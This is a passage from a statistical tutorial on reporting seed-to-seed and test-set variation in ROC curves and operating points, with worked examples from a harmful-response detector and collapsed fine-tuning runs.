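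A developer may instead have to catch 95% of harmful outputs and want to know how many harmless ones this will block. Horizontal averaging suits this case because it takes the mean FPR at each TPR.

Hogan and Adams show by simulation that choosing the wrong averaging method can change which classifier looks better. They generated scores for 100 data sets and then shifted all the scores in each data set by a random amount. This changed the threshold average but left the vertical average about the same. In another version, the shifts also separated the two classes more widely in some data sets, which improved the vertical average but left the threshold average about the same. A researcher could therefore miss a real difference with either method. Hogan and Adams also found that a tutorial for one popular software package averages cross-validation curves vertically, while a tutorial for another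 averages them by threshold.

### Why a pointwise band misses whole curves

A pointwise 95% band contains 95% of the curves at each FPR, but different curves can fall outside it at different FPRs. If five of 100 curves are outside the band at an FPR of 1% and five others are outside it at 10%, the band contains 95 curves at each of these FPRs but only 90 at both.

If a band contains 95% of the curves at each of $K$ points, the share of curves that stay inside it at all $K$ points can be anywhere from $1 - 0.05K$ (or zero, if that is negative) to 95%. If the points were independent, the share would be $0.95^K$, which is 60% for ten points and 0.6% for 100. Neighbouring points on an ROC curve are strongly correlated, so the actual share is higher. A simultaneous 95% band is wide enough to contain 95% of the curves along their whole length.

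Macskassy and Provost, in *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves* (2004), measured the loss on a large public forest-cover data set. They trained one decision tree on 1,000 examples, then drew 1,000 samples of 12,500 items each from a pool of 125,000 test items and computed the tree's ROC curve on each sample. They built 95% bands from these samples by several methods, then drew 1,000 new samples and counted how many of the new curves stayed entirely inside each band.

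| 95% band | Construction | New curves entirely inside |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | percentiles of the TPR at each FPR, joined up | 30.5% |
| Threshold | percentiles of the TPR at each threshold, joined up | 0.2% |
| Working-Hotelling, pointwise | smooth curve that assumes normal scores, with an interval at each FPR | 9.2% |
| Working-Hotelling, simultaneous | the same smooth curve with wider intervals | 91.8% |
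| Joint regions | a box of constant size around every point | 97.4% |
| Fixed width | the whole curve shifted by a constant distance to either side | 95.8% |

The three bands made by joining pointwise intervals were all much too narrow. The vertical band's result is what one would expect from about 23 independent points, since $0.95^{23}$ is 31%. Using the mean and SD instead of percentiles hardly helped, with 33.1% of curves inside. The figure for the threshold band is probably too low, because the joined band leaves out the horizontal intervals. An earlier paper with the same title, *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves* (Macskassy, Provost and Littman, 2003), found that a vertical band on the same data held only 1.7% of new curves. The share evidently depends on details of the procedure, but both figures are far below 95%.

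Intervals that work well at single FPRs can still make a poor band. In *Pointwise ROC Confidence Bounds*, Macskassy, Provost and Rosset (2005) tested 90% intervals at single FPRs on simulated scores, for which they knew the true curve. With 10,000 test items, the vertical intervals contained the true TPR about 90% of the time at most FPRs.

A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of points. With 100 points, each interval would have to cover 99.95%. Macskassy and Provost rejected this as too conservative because the points are strongly dependent.

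### Bands that held up, and where they did not

The fixed-width band did best in these experiments. The method resamples the items of a single test set with replacement, draws the resulting curve and records its largest distance from the original curve. After 1,000 repetitions, it selects the distance that keeps 95% of the resampled curves entirely inside the band. The band's edges are the original curve shifted by this distance towards the upper left and the lower right. Because the method records the largest distance along the whole curve, it accounts for all the points at once.

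In *ROC Confidence Bands* (2005), Macskassy, Provost and Rosset checked the three simultaneous bands against a known true curve. They simulated normally distributed scores for classifiers with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.98 and test sets of 25 to 10,000 items, and built 1,000 bands at the 90% level for each combination. The fixed-width band contained the true curve close to 90% of the time, except when the test set was very small, or when it was large and the classifier was weak. The joint regions were too wide in nearly all settings.

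The Working-Hotelling band assumes normal scores, but it failed even on simulated scores that were normal. It was too narrow at low FPRs, where the fitted curve always starts at (0, 0) regardless of the data. On the forest data, the share of curves inside the band fell from 91.8% to 35.0% when the test samples grew from 12,500 to 25,000 items, probably because more data narrows the band around a smooth curve that has slightly the wrong shape.

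A band for the curve from the next test set must be wider than one for the true curve, just as a prediction interval is wider than a confidence interval. Macskassy and colleagues therefore widened the fixed-width band by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which is the prediction interval's $\sqrt{1+1/n}$ with $n = 1$. Their derivation approximates the distribution of the largest distance as normal, and in the simulations the widened bands were slightly too wide in most settings.

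On real data, the widened bands were slightly too narrow instead. Across nine data sets and five kinds of classifier, they contained an average of 85% of new curves with 100 training examples and 87% with 2,500, against a target of 90%. These averages exclude a tenth data set, on which the band often contained no new curves. Only about 4% of its items belonged to the smaller class, which the authors tentatively give as the reason. Harmful outputs are often as rare in realistic test sets, so this data set may resemble a safety filter's data more closely than the other nine do. Coverage was also low with small test sets in the 2004 experiment, where the fixed-width band contained only 47% of new curves when each sample had 625 items.

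The band's constant width is also a drawback at low FPR, the end of the curve that matters most for a filter. Macskassy and colleagues found the band too wide at both ends, and new curves that left it generally did so in the middle. The joint regions are also too wide at low FPR. At the 95% level, their boxes have a half-width of $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ along the FPR axis, where $n$ is the number of harmless items. With 1,000 harmless outputs this is 4.3 percentage points, so at an observed FPR of 1% the box extends from zero to 5.3%.

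All these experiments kept the trained classifier fixed and varied only the test items. The argument against joining pointwise intervals applies equally to curves from different seeds, but the percentages may differ. If some seeds produce classifiers that are better at every FPR, the curves rarely cross, and more of them will stay entirely inside a pointwise band.

### A simultaneous band from repeated runs

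A band for repeated training can use the same idea as the fixed-width band, but with a width that varies with the spread of the runs. For $n$ runs, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a grid of FPRs $u_1, \dots, u_K$ in the range of interest. At each one, calculate the mean TPR $\bar{R}(u_k)$ and the SD across runs $s(u_k)$.
2. Draw $n$ runs with replacement, taking each run's whole curve, and calculate their mean curve $\bar{R}^*(u)$.
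3. Record the largest standardised deviation along the curve:

$$M = \max_k \frac{|\bar{R}^*(u_k) - \bar{R}(u_k)|}{s(u_k)/\sqrt{n}}.$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and let $c$ be the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
5. Draw the band $\bar{R}(u_k) \pm c\, s(u_k)/\sqrt{n}$.

Suppose the mean TPRs at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 20% are 70%, 85% and 95%, with SEs of 2, 1 and 0.5 points. One resample gives means of 73%, 86.2% and 95.3%. The standardised deviations are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.6, so the recorded value is the largest, 1.5. If the 95th percentile of the recorded values over all resamples is 2.6, the band is 70% ± 5.2 points, 85% ± 2.6 points and 95% ± 1.3 points.

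Taking whole curves in step 2 preserves the correlation between neighbouring points. If whole curves shift up or down from run to run, $c$ stays near 1.96, the usual factor for a single point. If a curve behaved like 23 independent points, $c$ would be about 3.1. Limiting the grid to FPRs at which someone might operate the filter usually gives a smaller $c$ and a narrower band. The grid should leave out any FPR at which all runs have the same TPR, since the SD there is zero.

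This band describes the mean curve over all possible runs. With ten runs, it tends to be too narrow, for the same reason as the bootstrap interval for a single mean. It also cannot reflect any kind of failure that none of the ten runs showed. Because the band is symmetric, it can extend above a TPR of 1.

Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves and Confidence Bands for Support Vector Machines*, describe a band that uses percentiles instead of an SD. Like the D0 classifier, their classifier moves along the curve when the training penalty is changed, rather than the threshold. They randomly reweight the test items many times, producing a curve each time. The band uses the narrowest pair of pointwise percentiles, such as the 0.2th and the 99.8th, that keeps 95% of these curves entirely inside. It can be asymmetric and never leaves the range from 0 to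 1. Its mathematical guarantee holds for large samples and excludes FPRs below a small limit that the user chooses.

The same search works on mean curves from resampled runs, but the band may contain a smaller share of new curves than of the curves used to build it. In 2003, Macskassy and colleagues picked a band by rank in a similar way. It contained 96.8% of the curves used to choose it and 86.2% of new ones. Most of the misses were small, and 95% of the new curves had no more than about 2% of their points outside the band.

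A band for the next run's curve is the counterpart of a prediction interval. One way to build it is to calculate the mean and SD from about ten runs, then train 19 more and record each one's largest deviation from that mean, in units of $s(u)$ rather than $s(u)/\sqrt{n}$. Let $c$ be the largest of the 19 values. By the ranking argument in the first section, the next run's curve stays within $\bar{R}(u) \pm c\,s(u)$ on the grid with probability 19/20, or 95%, whatever the distribution. This takes about 30 runs, which require little compute for a probe but a lot for a large fine-tuned model.

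### Displays that do not rely on an SD

A pointwise quantile band shows, for instance, the median TPR at each FPR with the middle half of the runs shaded around it. It can follow skewed results, which an SD bar cannot. It is still a pointwise band, however, and the line through the medians may not be the curve of any run:

| Run | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 20% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
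| 1 | 60% | 70% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 85% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 98% |
| Median | 50% | 80% | 95% |

The median line takes one value from each run, and no single run reaches 50% at the first point, 80% at the second and 95% at the last. A developer who chose a filter from the median line would therefore be choosing one that nobody trained. The same is true of a mean curve.

With ten runs, the simplest display is all ten curves drawn as thin lines. Readers can then see whether the curves cross, whether a poor run is poor everywhere or only at low FPRs, and whether the runs form two groups. With hundreds of runs, the lines overlap too much to tell apart, although making them transparent helps.

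A curve boxplot, which statisticians call a functional boxplot, summarises many curves while treating each one as a whole. It ranks the runs by depth, a measure of how central each curve is. A run's depth is commonly defined as the share of the FPR range over which its curve lies between the curves of two runs, averaged over all pairs of runs. The deepest curve serves as the median and, unlike a line of pointwise medians, comes from an actual run. The box is the region that the deepest half of the curves spans. To find outliers, one extends the box up and down by 1.5 times its height at each FPR, and draws any run that leaves this wider region as a separate line.

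Depth is informative only with more than a handful of runs. In the table above, each run lies between the other two at one of the three FPRs, so all three are equally deep. Depth also gives every part of the FPR range the same weight, as the AUROC does. If only FPRs below 2% matter, the author should calculate depth on that range alone. If half the runs collapse, the box may span both groups and look like ordinary spread, so the thin lines remain a useful check.

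### A band with and without test-set variation

A reader also needs to know which sources of variation a band includes. Gamst, Reyes and Walker (2017), in *Estimating the Operating Characteristics of Ensemble Methods*, drew both versions for a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. Each tree trains on a random resample of the data and considers a random subset of the features at each split. The forest's threshold is the number of votes needed for a positive answer.

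The researchers split 1,000 image categories arbitrarily into two halves. They trained forests of 256 trees on 10,000 images to predict which half an image belonged to, and tested them on 10,000 images. Two forests with the same training data and test set had visibly different ROC curves. The difference came entirely from random choices during training, but a reader who saw only the curves would probably conclude that one algorithm was better.

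To calculate the band, Gamst and colleagues did not need to train many forests. They trained 4,096 trees once and recorded, for each test image, the share $p$ of trees that voted positive. A new forest of $m$ trees then gives the image at least $t$ positive votes with probability

$$q = \sum_{k=t}^{m} \binom{m}{k} p^k (1-p)^{m-k}.$$

Averaging $q$ over the positive images gives the expected TPR across all possible forests, and averaging it over the negative images gives the expected FPR. This shortcut works because a forest consists of separately trained trees. For a single neural network, estimating these expected rates requires repeated training.

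To include test-set variation, they also imitated a new test set by giving each image a random number of copies, averaging one. This widened the 95% band. Both forests' curves lay inside both bands, so training randomness alone could explain the difference between the two curves.

Two approximations affect the band widths. The calculation treats a forest's errors on different images as independent, although the same trees vote on all of them. An unusual forest may err on many similar images at once, which would make the band for training randomness too narrow. The version with test-set variation also divides by the original number of images, although the number of copies varies. This hardly matters at low FPRs but exaggerates the variation of a high TPR. If all forests agreed on every image and the TPR were 0.9, the calculated variance would be ten times too large.

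When Gamst and colleagues then compared different settings for the forests, they left out test-set variation because all the forests shared one test set. That is reasonable for deciding which setting does better on those images. For a claim about new images, it would be better to resample the images and calculate the difference between the two settings on each resample. Errors that both settings make on the same images then cancel, and the remaining variation shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of test set.

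## A detector of harmful responses trained with three seeds

In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of harmful language-model responses with three seeds for each of six combinations of model and data set. In the case examined most closely here, the AUROC hardly changed between seeds, but one run flagged nearly twice as many safe responses as another. Three runs are enough to show that the number of safe responses flagged varies, but they leave the SD and shape of its distribution almost unknown.

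### What changed between the seeds

The detector reads a language model's internal activations as the model writes a response. It matches each token's activation to the nearest entry in a codebook of 800 recurring activation patterns. A small recurrent network then processes the activations and matched patterns in order and produces two scores, both with a threshold of 0.5. The response score rates the completed text. The streaming score is a running risk score that can only rise, and the detector flags a response if this score crosses the threshold at any token.

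In the runs below, the detector screened responses from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model. The test set of the WildGuard benchmark has 1,441 safe and 284 harmful responses, and the test set of the S-Eval benchmark has 467 safe and 533 harmful ones. The table gives the mean and SD over seeds 42, 43 and 44. F1 combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful.

| Test set and score | FPR | AUROC | F1 |
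|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, response | 0.0354 ± 0.0127 | 0.9753 ± 0.0009 | 0.8382 ± 0.0039 |
| WildGuard, streaming | 0.0333 ± 0.0103 | 0.9754 ± 0.0013 | 0.8357 ± 0.0062 |
| S-Eval, response | 0.0607 ± 0.0279 | 0.9837 ± 0.0008 | 0.9296 ± 0.0112 |
| S-Eval, streaming | 0.0592 ± 0.0216 | 0.9834 ± 0.0008 | 0.9312 ± 0.0105 |

Each seed determined both the random choices in training the detector and the split of the labelled responses into training and validation sets. Because nine-tenths of the responses went into the training set, any two runs shared about 90% of their training examples. All three runs used the same test set and reused the codebook and training settings from seed 42. The SDs therefore reflect training randomness and small differences in the data, but not the variation that a new codebook would add, as Garg and colleagues point out.

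The paper's discussion of these runs notes that the ranking measures change little and that F1 stays close to the main results. It does not comment on the FPR, whose SD is between 31% and 46% of its mean in the four rows above.

### Why the ranking held and the operating point moved

The published figures are enough to reconstruct the three WildGuard runs for the response score. Seed 42 had an FPR of 5.0%, or 72 false alarms. Given the mean and SD, the other two runs must have had either 42 and 39 false alarms or 43 and 38, so their FPRs were just under 3% and about 2.7%. The F1 scores imply a TPR of 90% for seed 42 and of 82% to 84% for the other two. Seed 42 had the most false alarms but also caught the most harmful responses, so the three runs seem to lie at different points along nearly the same ROC curve.

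A shift in the scores alone could produce this pattern. If the scores of safe responses are roughly normal on some scale, an FPR of 5.0% puts the threshold 1.64 SDs above their mean, and an FPR of 2.8% puts it 1.91 SDs above. Lowering every score by about a quarter of an SD would therefore reduce the FPR from 5.0% to 2.8%. It would not change the ranking of the responses, so the AUROC would stay the same.

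The training procedure did little to prevent such shifts. In each run, Garg and colleagues kept the version of the detector with the highest average precision on validation data. Like the AUROC, average precision depends only on the ranking, so the versions kept from two runs can rank responses equally well but have different score levels. F1 does depend on the threshold, but it changed little between runs. Compared with seed 42, the other runs had about 30 fewer false alarms and missed about 20 more harmful responses, and these changes nearly cancel in F1.

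The choice of seed also affects a comparison in the paper's main results, which use only seed 42. With that seed, the detector's FPR is 5.0%, almost twice the 2.6% of Kelp, a rival detector that also reads activations. With either of the other seeds, the two FPRs would have been about equal. Seed 42 also had the highest FPR of the three runs on S-Eval, with 41 false alarms against 29 and 15 for the other two.

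The number of false alarms seems to vary more with the seed than with the test data, whereas for the D0 classifier the test data mattered more. One run's count would vary with an SD of about 7 across new sets of 1,441 safe responses, while the counts from the three runs have an SD of 18.

AUROC also varied less than TPR across seeds in a chemistry model. *Adsorbate-Free Screening of Dissociative Water Adsorption on Nickel Nanoparticles* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.970 ± 0.009 for a neural network trained with five seeds, and a TPR of 0.710 ± 0.062 at a fixed threshold of 0.80. One seed had a TPR of only 0.602 but a precision of 0.984, higher than the average of 0.953, so its scores were probably lower overall. Its AUROC was also below average, however, so this shift explains only part of its low TPR.

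### Fixing the false positive rate

If a developer sets the threshold separately for each run to get the same FPR, shifting all of a run's scores equally has no effect, because the threshold shifts with them. The TPR then varies between runs only because they rank responses differently near that FPR.

*SHIFT-M3* (2026), which screens heart recordings for mismatched records, follows this convention. Over three seeds, its TPR at an FPR of 5% was 97.56% ± 0.09 points for one type of mismatch and 90.28% ± 1.03 points for another. The AUROC for the second type had an SD of 0.23 points, so even without threshold shifts, the TPR at a fixed FPR can vary several times as much as the AUROC.

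In practice, a developer has to set the threshold on validation data, and this adds an error of its own. The WildGuard validation part for Qwen3-8B holds about 794 safe responses. If the threshold lets 5% of them through as false alarms, the FPR on new responses of the same kind will vary with an SD of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{794}} \approx 0.0077,$$

or 0.8 percentage points. That is smaller than the 1.3 points seen at the fixed threshold, but it is not negligible. At a target of 1%, the threshold would depend on about eight validation responses, and the SD would be 0.35 points, a third of the target.

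The validation data may also differ from the test data. Garg and colleagues balanced their WildGuard training pool so that harmful responses, refusals and other safe responses each made up a third, but they did not balance the test set. A refusal is presumably easier to recognise as safe than a frank answer about a sensitive topic. If the test set has a different share of refusals, a threshold that gives an FPR of 5% on the validation data will give a different FPR on the test set, and the error will be in the same direction for every seed. Garg and colleagues used thresholds set at a validation FPR of at most 5% to compare how early two detectors flag a response, but the results for the three seeds use a threshold of 0.5.

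An author who has saved the scores can report the spread of both rates on the test set without more training, first at the fixed threshold and then with each run's threshold set on validation data.

### Intervals for the mean, the next run and the SD

For three runs, the factor from Student's t distribution is 4.303. The 95% confidence interval for the mean FPR of the response score on WildGuard is

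$$0.0354 \pm 4.303 \times \frac{0.0127}{\sqrt{3}} = 0.0354 \pm 0.0316,$$

or about 0.4% to 6.7%. The average run of this recipe might block one safe response in 250 or one in 15. With ten runs and the same SD, the half-width would fall from 3.2 points to 0.9, partly because of the larger number of runs and partly because the factor drops to 2.262.

The 95% prediction interval for a fourth run is

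$$0.0354 \pm 4.303 \times 0.0127 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.0354 \pm 0.0631,$$

which runs from −2.8% to 9.9%. A negative FPR is impossible, so the normal model cannot be right at this distance from the mean. Cutting the interval off at zero would hide the problem without correcting the upper end. Calculating the interval on the logits of the three rates and converting back gives about 0.6% to 17%. This range is at least possible, but it relies on the logits being normal, which three runs cannot confirm.

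Both intervals are wide mainly because three runs determine the SD so poorly. For normal runs, $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For $n=3$, the middle 95% of that distribution lies between 0.0506 and 7.38, so the 95% interval for the true SD is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{7.38}} \le \sigma \le s\sqrt{\frac{2}{0.0506}}, \quad\text{or}\quad 0.52\,s \le \sigma \le 6.3\,s.$$

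For the FPR, this gives a true SD between 0.7 and 8.0 points. Skewed or heavy-tailed results would make the estimate less reliable still.

Three seeds also give only weak evidence about differences between SDs. With responses from Llama-3.1-8B instead of Qwen3-8B, the FPR on WildGuard was 0.0369 ± 0.0040, an SD about a third as large. The variances differ by a factor of about 10, but if both recipes had the same true SD and normally distributed runs, a ratio at least this far from 1 in either direction would occur 18% of the time. The seed table therefore does not establish that one detector is steadier than the other.

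### Three runs cannot reveal skew

Two of the three WildGuard runs lie close together and the third lies well above them, which might suggest a distribution with a long upper tail. The sample skewness, calculated with $n$ as the divisor in both moments, is between 0.65 and 0.69, depending on which pair of counts is right. Cox (2010), in *The limits of sample skewness and kurtosis*, reviews a little-known bound on this statistic:

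$$|g_1| \le \frac{n-2}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

For three runs the limit is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, so no sample of three could reproduce it. With ten runs the limit is 2.67. Cox also shows by simulation that the estimate can be much too low even when it is below the limit. Samples of 50 from a lognormal distribution with a skewness of 6.2 had an average sample skewness of 2.6, although the limit for 50 values is 7.

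The observed skewness is close to the maximum, but this is weak evidence that the underlying distribution is skewed. With three results, the skewness depends only on where the middle one lies between the other two. It is zero if the middle result is halfway and 0.71 in absolute value if two results coincide. For three draws from a normal distribution, the skewness equals $0.71\cos\varphi$, where the angle $\varphi$ is uniformly distributed, so the most common values are near the two limits, where two results are close together and the third is apart. About 16% to 26% of normal samples would be at least as skewed as the three WildGuard runs.

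Three symmetrically spaced results would not have been reassuring either. The worst 5% of a recipe's runs matter, and three runs have an 86% chance of including none of them.

### A bootstrap with three or four runs

Resampling does not solve the problem, because it can only reuse the observed runs. Three runs have $3^3 = 27$ equally likely ordered resamples. One contains only the lowest run and another only the highest, each with a probability of 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% percentile interval leaves out at each end, so the interval for the mean is the full range of the data, here about 2.7% to 5.0%. The t distribution gives 0.4% to 6.7%. If the true distribution is symmetrical, the range of three runs contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

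Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) describe such intervals with unusual care in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*. They trained an object detector for a camera on a recycling bin and tested whether adding artificial images to 86 real photographs improved it. For the main comparisons, they used the same four seeds in every condition and calculated intervals from all $4^4 = 256$ resamples.

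They use the bootstrap only to describe the four runs. They write that when the interval for a difference excludes zero, it shows agreement across these runs, "not population-level significance". They note that a two-sided sign test could not reach the usual 5% level even if all four seeds favoured the same condition. The chance of such agreement with no true difference is $2 \times (1/2)^4$, or 12.5%. They plot every seed as a dot and state that the intervals leave out the uncertainty from having only 31 test photographs.

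One of Behbahani and colleagues' comparisons shows why the dots are useful. Pasting hands into the artificial images appeared to raise the mean score, an average precision measure, by 0.034, with an interval from −0.063 to 0.199. One seed reached 0.739 with the hands and 0.461 without them, so the average difference over the other three seeds must have been about −0.05. If they had trained with that seed alone, they would have found a large improvement.

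### How many runs distribution-free statements need

If runs are independent and come from the same recipe, the next run falls outside the range of $n$ earlier runs with probability $2/(n+1)$. This follows from the ranking argument in the first section, which holds for any continuous distribution because it uses only the order of the results. For three runs the probability is 50%, so a fourth WildGuard run is as likely to fall outside the range of the first three, 2.7% to 5.0%, as inside it.

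The median over all possible runs is easier to bound. The range of $n$ runs excludes it only if all $n$ fall on the same side of it, which happens with probability $2 \times (1/2)^n$. For six runs this is 1 in 32, so the lowest and highest of six runs form a 97% confidence interval for the median. The same calculation shows that a two-sided sign test needs at least six matched seeds to reach the 5% level, even when all the differences have the same sign.

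A developer may want to know instead that the range contains at least a share $p$ of all future runs. Statisticians call such a range a tolerance interval. The share that the range covers has the same distribution as the second-largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1. It exceeds $p$ unless at least $n-1$ of those numbers fall below $p$, so the confidence is

$$1 - n\,p^{\,n-1} + (n-1)\,p^{\,n}.$$

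With $p = 0.95$, it takes 93 runs to reach 95% confidence. For industrial quality control, Minitab's *What is a tolerance interval?* similarly recommends about 90 observations or more, and the statistical software vendor SigmaZone warns that 25 observations give only about 35.8% confidence.

| Runs | True SD as a multiple of the observed SD, if runs are normal | Chance that the next run falls outside the range | Confidence that the range contains the median | Confidence that the range holds 95% of runs |
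|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 50% | 75% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 0.62 to 2.5 | 29% | 97% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 18% | 99.8% | 8.6% |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.4 | 7.7% | over 99.9% | 35.8% |
| 39 | 0.82 to 1.3 | 5.0% | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 93 | 0.87 to 1.2 | 2.1% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The rows for 39 and 93 runs use 95% in different senses. The range of 39 runs is a 95% prediction interval because it covers 95% of future runs on average, over all the sets of 39 runs that a laboratory might have trained. The range covers 99% of future runs for some sets and 90% for others, and it covers at least 95% for only 59% of sets. With 93 runs, the range covers at least 95% of future runs for 95% of sets.

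A developer who worries only about a high FPR needs fewer runs. The probability that the next run has a higher FPR than all $n$ earlier runs is $1/(n+1)$, which is 5% at 19 runs. To have 95% confidence that at most 5% of all runs would have an FPR above the highest observed, the developer needs 59 runs, the smallest $n$ for which $0.95^n$ is at most 0.05.

That many runs are practical for this detector if the codebook stays fixed. On the WildGuard responses from Qwen3-8B, Garg and colleagues trained the detector in 0.45 hours on part of one graphics processor, so 93 runs would take about 42 hours. Training the codebook took another 9.2 hours, so repeating both steps 93 times would take about 900 hours. Repeating both steps six times would take 58 hours, enough for a 97% interval for the median FPR of the full training procedure.

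## One failed run among ten fine-tuned text classifiers

When training fails outright in some runs, the results split into a good group and a collapsed one. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) list every run of one such experiment in *Persuasion Index*. They trained a text classifier with ten seeds on each of four datasets, and one of the 40 runs flagged nothing.

### Forty runs of one classifier

The classifier predicts whether an argument is persuasive. Gong and colleagues compared it with their own method, which scores texts on 15 rhetorical dimensions such as evidence and sentiment. To build the classifier, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, by training it further on labelled examples. They kept the split between training and test data fixed, so the ten runs on each dataset differ only in their seed. In each run they chose the threshold that maximised the TPR minus the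 FPR on validation data, and applied it unchanged to the test data.

The classifiers in this paper detect persuasive arguments instead of harmful outputs, and the paper calls the TPR "recall". Two of the datasets contain pairs of arguments, and a positive answer means that the first argument is more convincing. The table gives means and SDs over the ten seeds.

| Dataset | Texts | Accuracy | TPR | Lowest and highest TPR |
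|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKP | pairs of arguments from debate forums | 0.697 ± 0.139 | 0.715 ± 0.191 | 0.29, 0.95 |
| CMV | replies on a Reddit debating forum | 0.510 ± 0.022 | 0.590 ± 0.256 | 0.14, 0.84 |
| IBM | pairs of debate arguments | 0.543 ± 0.061 | 0.441 ± 0.261 | 0.00, 0.84 |
| Anthropic | arguments by people and language models | 0.540 ± 0.108 | 0.424 ± 0.303 | 0.06, 0.90 |

Only the Anthropic dataset contains AI-written text, so it is the closest of the four to a screening task, although a persuasive argument is not necessarily harmful. It records how strongly participants agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument. Gong and colleagues counted the argument as persuasive if agreement rose by more than one point.

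The TPR varied most on the Anthropic data (SD 0.303), but the run that flagged nothing was on the IBM data. The paper reports that run's precision, TPR and F1 as zero, although precision is undefined when nothing is flagged. The run's accuracy was 50.75%, the share of negative pairs in the test set. Its FPR was zero, the best possible value, so including this failed run would make the mean FPR over the ten runs look better.

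### The TPR alone does not identify a failed run

All ten Anthropic runs did little better than guessing. Their TPRs alone suggest a mixture of good and bad classifiers, but their FPRs, which can be calculated from the published figures, rise with the TPRs. The run with the highest TPR, 90.2%, had an FPR of 86.8%, and the run with the lowest TPR, 5.9%, had an FPR of 4.8%. The TPR exceeded the FPR by only 2 percentage points on average and by 8 in the best run, so all ten operating points lie near the diagonal.

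Gong and colleagues set the threshold to maximise the difference between the TPR and the FPR on validation data, which can explain the wide spread. If scores carry no information, the two rates are equal at every threshold apart from sampling noise, so that noise determines which threshold is chosen. With a large validation set, the chosen point is equally likely to fall anywhere along the ROC diagonal. The TPR would then be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and an SD of $1/\sqrt{12} = 0.289$. The observed mean of 0.424 and SD of 0.303 are not far off, so the observed SD mostly reflects a nearly arbitrary choice of threshold.

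On the IBM data, three runs had TPRs clearly above their FPRs, by 17, 24 and 32 points. In the other seven, including the run that flagged nothing, the difference was between −7 and +7 points, which sampling error on 400 test pairs could explain. Seven of the ten runs had therefore learned nothing measurable, although only one of them had a TPR and FPR of zero.

The UKP runs split most clearly into two groups. Six had accuracies between 76.8% and 84.5%, and four had accuracies between 51.8% and 59.0%. The mean of 69.7% falls between the groups, more than 7 points from the nearest run. However, the groups' TPRs overlap, since one low-accuracy run reached 75% and one high-accuracy run reached only 64%.

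This split affects one of the paper's main comparisons. For their significance tests, Gong and colleagues used an eleventh RoBERTa run, with seed 42, which they left out of the averages. Its accuracy on UKP was 59.5%, similar to the weak group's. Their own method scored 77.5%, and the 18-point difference was highly significant. Yet four of the other ten RoBERTa runs scored above 77.5%. The tests account for the choice of test pairs but not for the choice of seed.

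### Collapsed runs before and since

Researchers have known about such failures since the early work on BERT, the model on which RoBERTa builds. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times across four tasks, changing only the random seeds. On two of the smaller tasks, the distribution of results had two peaks, one of which consisted of runs that had diverged during training and did about as well as a classifier that always predicts the most frequent label.

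Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced the failures to vanishing gradients, where the training signal became so weak in the lower layers that they hardly changed. To fix this, they used smaller steps at the start of training and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of three. On a test of grammatical judgement, this reduced the SD over 25 seeds from 25.6 points to 1.8. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) likewise found that the degenerate runs disappeared after corrections to the training procedure.

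Large variation between seeds is still common. In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) trained nine kinds of model with 100 seeds each on up to three tasks: judging the sentiment of financial news, detecting fake news and answering yes-or-no questions. According to the abstract, the F1 of transformer models such as BERT had an SD above 0.075 in nine of 11 cases, but the tables show eight, with a ninth at 0.073. Conventional methods such as logistic regression had SDs of at most 0.009.

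Yuan and Zobel conclude that the transformers' results are "effectively unknown", which is true of the next run but not of the average. Even for the most variable model, with an SD of 0.21, the standard error of the mean over 100 seeds is 0.021. Yuan and Zobel do not count failed runs, so their SDs alone cannot show how much of the variation comes from failures. Their box plots for the sentiment task cannot show this either, because one box may span two separate groups of runs.

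A failed run can also have a very small error bar if the bar covers only test-set variation. When Yuan and Zobel resampled the test set for one RoBERTa run on fake news, the run had a recall of 0.50 with an SD of 0.000, an accuracy of 0.67 and a precision of 0.34. A classifier that gives every statement the same label would have the same values, with precision and recall averaged over the two classes, and its recall would be exactly 0.50 on every resample.

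### Nine good runs and one at zero

Suppose a developer trains a screening classifier ten times. Nine runs have a TPR of 0.90 and one has a TPR of 0. The mean is 0.81, and the squared deviations add up to $9 \times 0.09^2 + 0.81^2 = 0.729$, so the SD is $\sqrt{0.729/9} = 0.285$. The table shows the usual summaries of these runs.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean ± 1 SD | 0.53 to 1.09 |
| 95% t interval for the mean | 0.61 to 1.01 |
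| 95% percentile bootstrap interval for the mean | 0.63 to 0.90 |
| 95% prediction interval for the next run | 0.13 to 1.49 |
| Median | 0.90 |
| Mean after trimming 10% at each end | 0.90 |

The SD bar extends above 1, the maximum possible TPR, and is centred on a TPR that no run had. The prediction interval extends even further, yet it excludes 0, the result of one of the ten runs. Converting to logits, which helped with the harmful-response detector, is impossible here because the logit of 0 is minus infinity.

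The bootstrap interval stays within the possible range, but its lower limit is too optimistic. A resample that contains the collapsed run $K$ times has a mean of $0.90 - 0.09K$. About 35% of resamples do not contain it, and only 1.3% contain it four times or more, so the 2.5th percentile is at $K = 3$, where the mean is 0.63. Collapse rates of up to 44.5% are compatible with one failure in ten, as calculated below, and at 44.5% the mean would be 0.50.

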